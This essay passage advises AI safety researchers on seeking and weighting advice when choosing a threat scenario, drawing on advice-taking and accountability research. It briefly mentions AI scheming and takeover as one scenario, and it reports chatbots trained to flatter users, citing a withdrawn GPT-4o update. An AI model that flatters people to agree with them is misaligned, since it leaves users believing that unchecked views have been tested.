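Besides asking an opponent whether she has understood their case, a researcher can ask peers and advisers about things she can't easily see in herself. Judging personal fit means comparing oneself with a typical competent worker, but an interpretability researcher may have watched only three or four people learn her job. A mentor who has supervised twenty has a much better idea of what is typical. If the researcher's first useful result took six months, she may think she is slow, while the mentor knows that most newcomers took ten.

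A colleague of several years may also notice that a researcher has given different reasons over time for the same conclusion. Suppose she said in 2023 that she worked on scenario A (AI hides its aims, then takes over) because it was the most likely catastrophe. In 2024 she said it was because few others did, and in 2026 because she was too specialised to do anything else. Each reason may be good, but someone who heard all three will wonder whether any of them kept her working on it, and she may not remember giving the first two.

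### How much weight people give to advice

Psychologists usually study advice with questions that have numerical answers. A person makes an estimate, sees someone else's, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

so 0 means that she ignored the adviser and 1 means that she adopted the adviser's number.

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid them a bonus for accuracy. The advice came from other students chosen at random, who should have been about as accurate, on average, as the students they advised. A sensible default would therefore have been to give the advice a weight of 0.5, the same as one's own estimate. The students gave it a mean weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5.

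In a sample question from the study, about when the Suez Canal opened, the first guess is 1905 and the advice is 1830. Their average is 1867 or 1868, close to the correct year, 1869. A student who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would have answered 1885. Averaging works so well here because one guess is too late and the other too early, so their errors nearly cancel, which would not happen if both were too late.

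Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, found that people discounted both good and poor advice, even though they could tell the difference. Advisers also lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. Yaniv suggests that people discount advice because they know their own reasons and not the adviser's. This explanation doesn't require that people want to be right. The students who knew more gave advice less weight, presumably because they could think of more support for their own answers.

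*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022), which covers 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, puts the average weight somewhat higher, at 0.39. The weight rose to 0.48 when the experimenters described the adviser in a way that suggested good advice. When people knew nothing special about the adviser, they gave the advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones.

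Because threat scenarios are extremely uncertain, these results suggest that an experienced specialist probably gives too little weight to advice, which helps her keep believing in the scenario that suits her skills. A newcomer who hears a famous researcher talk about timelines may defer too much and give up an advantage that the researcher doesn't know about.

Yaniv also found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own view. A researcher who puts A at 40% would then be more open to a colleague who says 35% than to a social scientist who says 10%. This is partly reasonable, since such a distant answer suggests that somebody has made a mistake, but it doesn't show who made it.

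Suppose her job has raised her estimate for scenario A from 10% to 20%, and she consults people who say 10%. In the opening section's invented table, A is her best choice only above about 13%. If she gives one adviser's estimate the average weight of 0.39, she ends up at 16%, and if she weights it equally with her own, she ends up at 15%. With equal weights, she needs three such advisers to reach 12.5% and choose scenario C (a small group seizes power with AI). If she has good independent reason to think that her job has biased her, she should give her own estimate less weight than theirs.

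Discounting advice may be more sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* points out that people in these experiments would do better if they took more advice, but that in everyday life trusting too easily can be very harmful. Most studies in the meta-analysis used anonymous advisers on a computer, who had nothing to sell.

### Thinking about a friend's problem

An adviser may also reason better about a researcher's choice of threat scenario because the choice isn't her own. Grossmann and Kross (2014), in *Exploring Solomon's Paradox*, asked 104 students in relationships to imagine that their own partner or their best friend's partner had been unfaithful. The students then answered questions about how much more they needed to know, whether to look for a compromise, how far they had considered other people's perspectives and how many ways things could turn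 out. Those thinking about a friend scored better on the combined measure by more than one standard deviation.

In a second experiment, with 120 students, those who thought about their own problem in the third person, using their own name, reasoned about as well as those who thought about a friend's. A third experiment found the same gap between reasoning about one's own problems and a friend's in people aged 20 to 40 and people aged 60 to 80, so more life experience did not remove it.

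The scores measure a style of reasoning, and nobody checked whether students with higher scores would have made better decisions. Reasoning about an unfaithful partner is also very different from choosing a threat scenario. A researcher who values compromise might split her week between A and C and do both badly. Still, she can easily write up her situation under another name and ask what that person should do. This won't tell her how she compares with other newcomers, so she still needs the mentor for that.

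### Explaining a choice to someone

People may think differently if they expect to explain themselves. Lerner and Tetlock's *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, when it increases it, and whether it changes what people think or only what they say.

One of the clearest experiments, *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989), asked 325 people for their thoughts on four political issues, including capital punishment and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some answered anonymously, while others expected to justify their opinions to another participant whose views were liberal, conservative or unknown. Some wrote down their thoughts before stating a position and others afterwards. Trained scorers rated how complex the thoughts were from 1 to 7. For example, a person who called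 capital punishment barbaric and saw nothing more to discuss got 1, while a person who felt torn between the horror of some crimes and the risk of executing someone innocent got 3.

| Whom they expected to answer to | Thoughts first, then position | Position first, then thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone of unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

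People's thinking was most complex when they didn't know the listener's views and hadn't yet taken a position. When they knew the listener's views, they shifted their stated opinions towards them. On a seven-point scale, they gave opinions about 0.7 points more liberal to a liberal and 0.4 points more conservative to a conservative. People who had already taken a position and had to defend it thought in simpler terms than people who answered anonymously.

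Stating a position anonymously did no harm (1.64 against 1.56). So a researcher can safely write down her preferred scenario before asking for advice, as long as she doesn't show it to the people she asks. If she does, she may spend the conversation defending it.

Complex thinking isn't always accurate, and even the best group averaged only 2.05. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite studies in which accountability made probability estimates more accurate, and others in which it made people stick with failing investments or pay attention to irrelevant details. Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. He said accountability helps only when people answer to someone they respect whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to justify what they have said or done before.

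AI safety researchers rarely meet Tetlock's conditions when they answer to a funder, whose views are often on its website. Outside the laboratory, people may be even more inclined to favour what they know their audience believes. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff of advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability sometimes led them to stress what was acceptable to the people they answered to, even when other information was more accurate. A researcher could get closer to Tetlock's conditions by having a friend choose a reviewer for her reasoning and name the reviewer only after she has written it down.

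She also has to decide what the reviewer should judge. Tetlock and Mellers compare holding intelligence analysts accountable for their results with holding them accountable for how they reached their conclusions. Nobody can yet check a probability for A against results, so a reviewer can only examine the reasoning. Such reviews can become a ritual, or reviewers can miss errors because they think too much like the person they are reviewing. A reviewer can, however, assess her fit by looking at what she has produced.

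### Five advisers who read the same report

Researchers who ask five colleagues and hear the same answer five times often feel reassured. How reassured they should be depends on whether the colleagues would also make the same mistakes. Suppose each adviser's error has variance σ² (the average squared error, if there is no overall bias), and the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ. The sum of n errors then contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the advisers' average:

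σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If five advisers' errors each have variance σ² and a pairwise correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average error is σ² × 3.4/5 = 0.68σ². The average of m independent advisers would have variance σ²/m, so these five are together about as accurate as 1/0.68, or about 1.5, independent advisers. If a single adviser is typically off by 20 percentage points, the average of five independent advisers would typically be off by about 9 points, and the average of these five by about 16.

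The correlation might arise because all five relied on a report that exaggerated how often AI systems hide their aims. Consulting more colleagues who read it can average out their individual mistakes but not the report's. At a correlation of 0.6, even a thousand of them would be worth less than 1.7 independent advisers. Two people from separate circles, with a correlation of 0.1, would be worth 1.8.

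Yaniv et al. (2012) report that people give outside opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. This wastes a lot of information if the advisers are independent, but less if they are correlated. At a correlation of 0.6, two advisers are worth 1.25 independent ones and eight are worth only 1.54.

Nobody has measured the correlation in AI safety, but there are reasons to expect a high one. *Transformer's The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field whose members often share funders, employers, friends and homes. One funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has put more than $205 million into work on transformative AI since January 2024, and it is also Transformer's main funder. A small circle of donors pays for many of the programmes that train new researchers. The article also quotes researchers who say that a small, overlapping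 group writes most of the papers claiming to find "scheming" in AI, the behaviour at the centre of scenario A, and may over-interpret the results.

Shared opinions do no harm if they come from shared good evidence, since only shared errors make extra advisers less useful. A researcher can partly find out whether her advisers share evidence or errors by asking each of them what they are relying on. If four of the five name the same forecast, their opinions are not independent. Greenblatt mostly leaves other people's opinions out of the probabilities he states, which makes this kind of repetition less likely and helps prevent information cascades. But people can still make the same mistake after reading the same misleading paper, even if they never hear one another's opinions.

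For the same reason, an outsider can be worth consulting even if she knows less. Suppose her errors have twice the variance of a colleague's but are uncorrelated with theirs. If the opinions are weighted optimally, adding hers to the five colleagues' raises their combined value from about 1.5 independent advisers to 2.0, which is more than any number of extra colleagues could achieve.

### What advisers want

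The person who knows most about a researcher's fit for a project often also needs someone to do it. A mentor with a grant for work on one threat scenario has a motive to think that a promising student should work on it, and the student's growing skill will seem to confirm this. The mentor may be sincere, since motivated reasoning affects advisers too.

Students' demand for advisers can also change which fields mentors work in. Transformer reports that this demand has drawn some academics in language processing into interpretability. It quotes two of them, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, who list the attractions as students who need advisers, funders who need people to fund, and free pizza. If a student asks one of these academics which field has the most opportunities, the answer may partly reflect demand from earlier students.

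Telling the student about the conflict of interest may not solve the problem. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues in which people estimated the value of some coins with help from advisers who stood to gain from high estimates. When the advisers had to disclose this interest, they exaggerated much more. The people they advised expected some exaggeration but badly underestimated it, so disclosure left them worse off. But these advisers had no reputation to lose. A mentor who will work with the student for years has more reason to be honest.

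Career organisations also have views on which scenarios matter. 80,000 Hours, for example, advises people on fit and publishes its own case that power-seeking AI is a serious danger. A reader can agree with that case and still treat it separately from advice about her own fit. The case concerns probability and general opportunity, and it probably shares sources with what she hears from colleagues. Even employers' best selection methods predict performance only moderately well, so she would probably learn more about her fit from trying the work for a month than from another opinion.

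Applicants to research training programmes also receive a kind of advice, because they treat the decision as a verdict on their fit. Applications to MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, have risen about twenty-fold over three years, according to Transformer, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. If a programme admits 5 of 100 applicants, and 20 of the 100 would be good at the work, it rejects at least 15 good applicants however well it chooses.

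Kairos, an organisation that helps people enter the field, has worded some of its decision emails to nudge people whose comparative advantage may lie elsewhere towards other options, while encouraging those who might read too much into a rejection. This seems sensible, though an email that helps one applicant could harm another, and Kairos has to guess how each will be affected. To find out whether such nudges help, an organisation could randomly send each applicant it is unsure about one of two versions, then ask a year later what they chose and how it went.

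### AI assistants as advisers

A chatbot is available at any hour and, unlike a human adviser, has no project to recruit students for. But people may not use its advice well. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 people judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence. People relied more on the better advisers, but still not enough, even when they were told their own accuracy and the adviser's. Relying too little on advice hurt their results most when the adviser was good.

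Unlike those advisers, chatbots can have a tendency to please, partly because companies train them on people's ratings, and people often like answers that agree with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. For someone choosing a threat scenario, a chatbot like this would be worse than no adviser, because she would keep her original preference and wrongly believe it had been checked.

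She can test for this with two separate conversations that contain the same facts. In one she says she is leaning towards A, and in the other towards C. If the chatbot supports her both times, its recommendation is not evidence of which is better. She can still ask it for objections, because she can check those herself. The chatbot will tend to make the same mistakes each time, so asking it five times is not like asking five people.

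### Whom to ask, and in what order

The evidence supports a fairly simple procedure, though nobody has tested it as a whole. For each threat scenario, the researcher first writes down her estimates of its probability, the general opportunity to work on it, and her own fit for that work. She also records which scenario she prefers and why. She dates the page and keeps it to herself, then consults three people in a set order.

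| Adviser | What to ask |
|---|---|
| Someone who knows her work and has no job to offer her | "Here are three jobs. Compared with other people you have seen do similar work, how well would I do each one?" |
| Someone who works on another scenario | "How likely are A, B and C? What could one more competent person achieve on each? What are you relying on?" |
| Someone outside the field | "Here are three options and the case for each. Which would you choose, and where is the reasoning weakest?" |

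Each person the researcher asks answers in writing before hearing her preference or the others' answers. The first adviser may still guess that she wants to stay where she is, and may want to be kind. Asking for a comparison makes it harder to just reassure her, because someone who says "you'd be great at all three" then has to say whom she would be better than.

The second adviser is also biased, but probably towards a different scenario. This is useful because his bias is less likely to match the researcher's. His estimates of what a worker could achieve should be most reliable for his own scenario, because he has seen projects fail there.

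The researcher consults the outsider last because by then she has other people's numbers and can write a better case for each option. She labels the options X, Y and Z and doesn't say which one she works on. After the outsider chooses, she shows him the dated page and any earlier ones, and asks whether she held each option to the same standard and whether her reasons have changed while her conclusion stayed the same.

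She waits until then to tell the first two advisers what she prefers and ask them to argue with it. They may change their minds, and sometimes they should, because she may know something they don't. But she keeps their original answers so she can see how much of their final agreement came after they knew what she wanted to hear.

She still has to decide how much weight to give each answer. Suppose the first adviser puts her fit for C at 0.5 instead of 0.75. If she averages his estimate with hers, C is worth 0.50 in the opening section's table, still more than the 0.45 for A. She should stay with A only if she gives his estimate more than three quarters of the weight, which would be reasonable if he has watched many people make the same move. When the answer depends this much on the weights, a month's trial on C is more useful than a fourth opinion.

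If she goes on to a fourth adviser, she also risks stopping when someone agrees with her. Suppose C is the better choice, but each adviser independently has a 30% chance of recommending A. If she is willing to ask up to five people, the chance that at least one of them recommends A is 83%. She can avoid this by listing her advisers before she asks any of them and counting all their answers.
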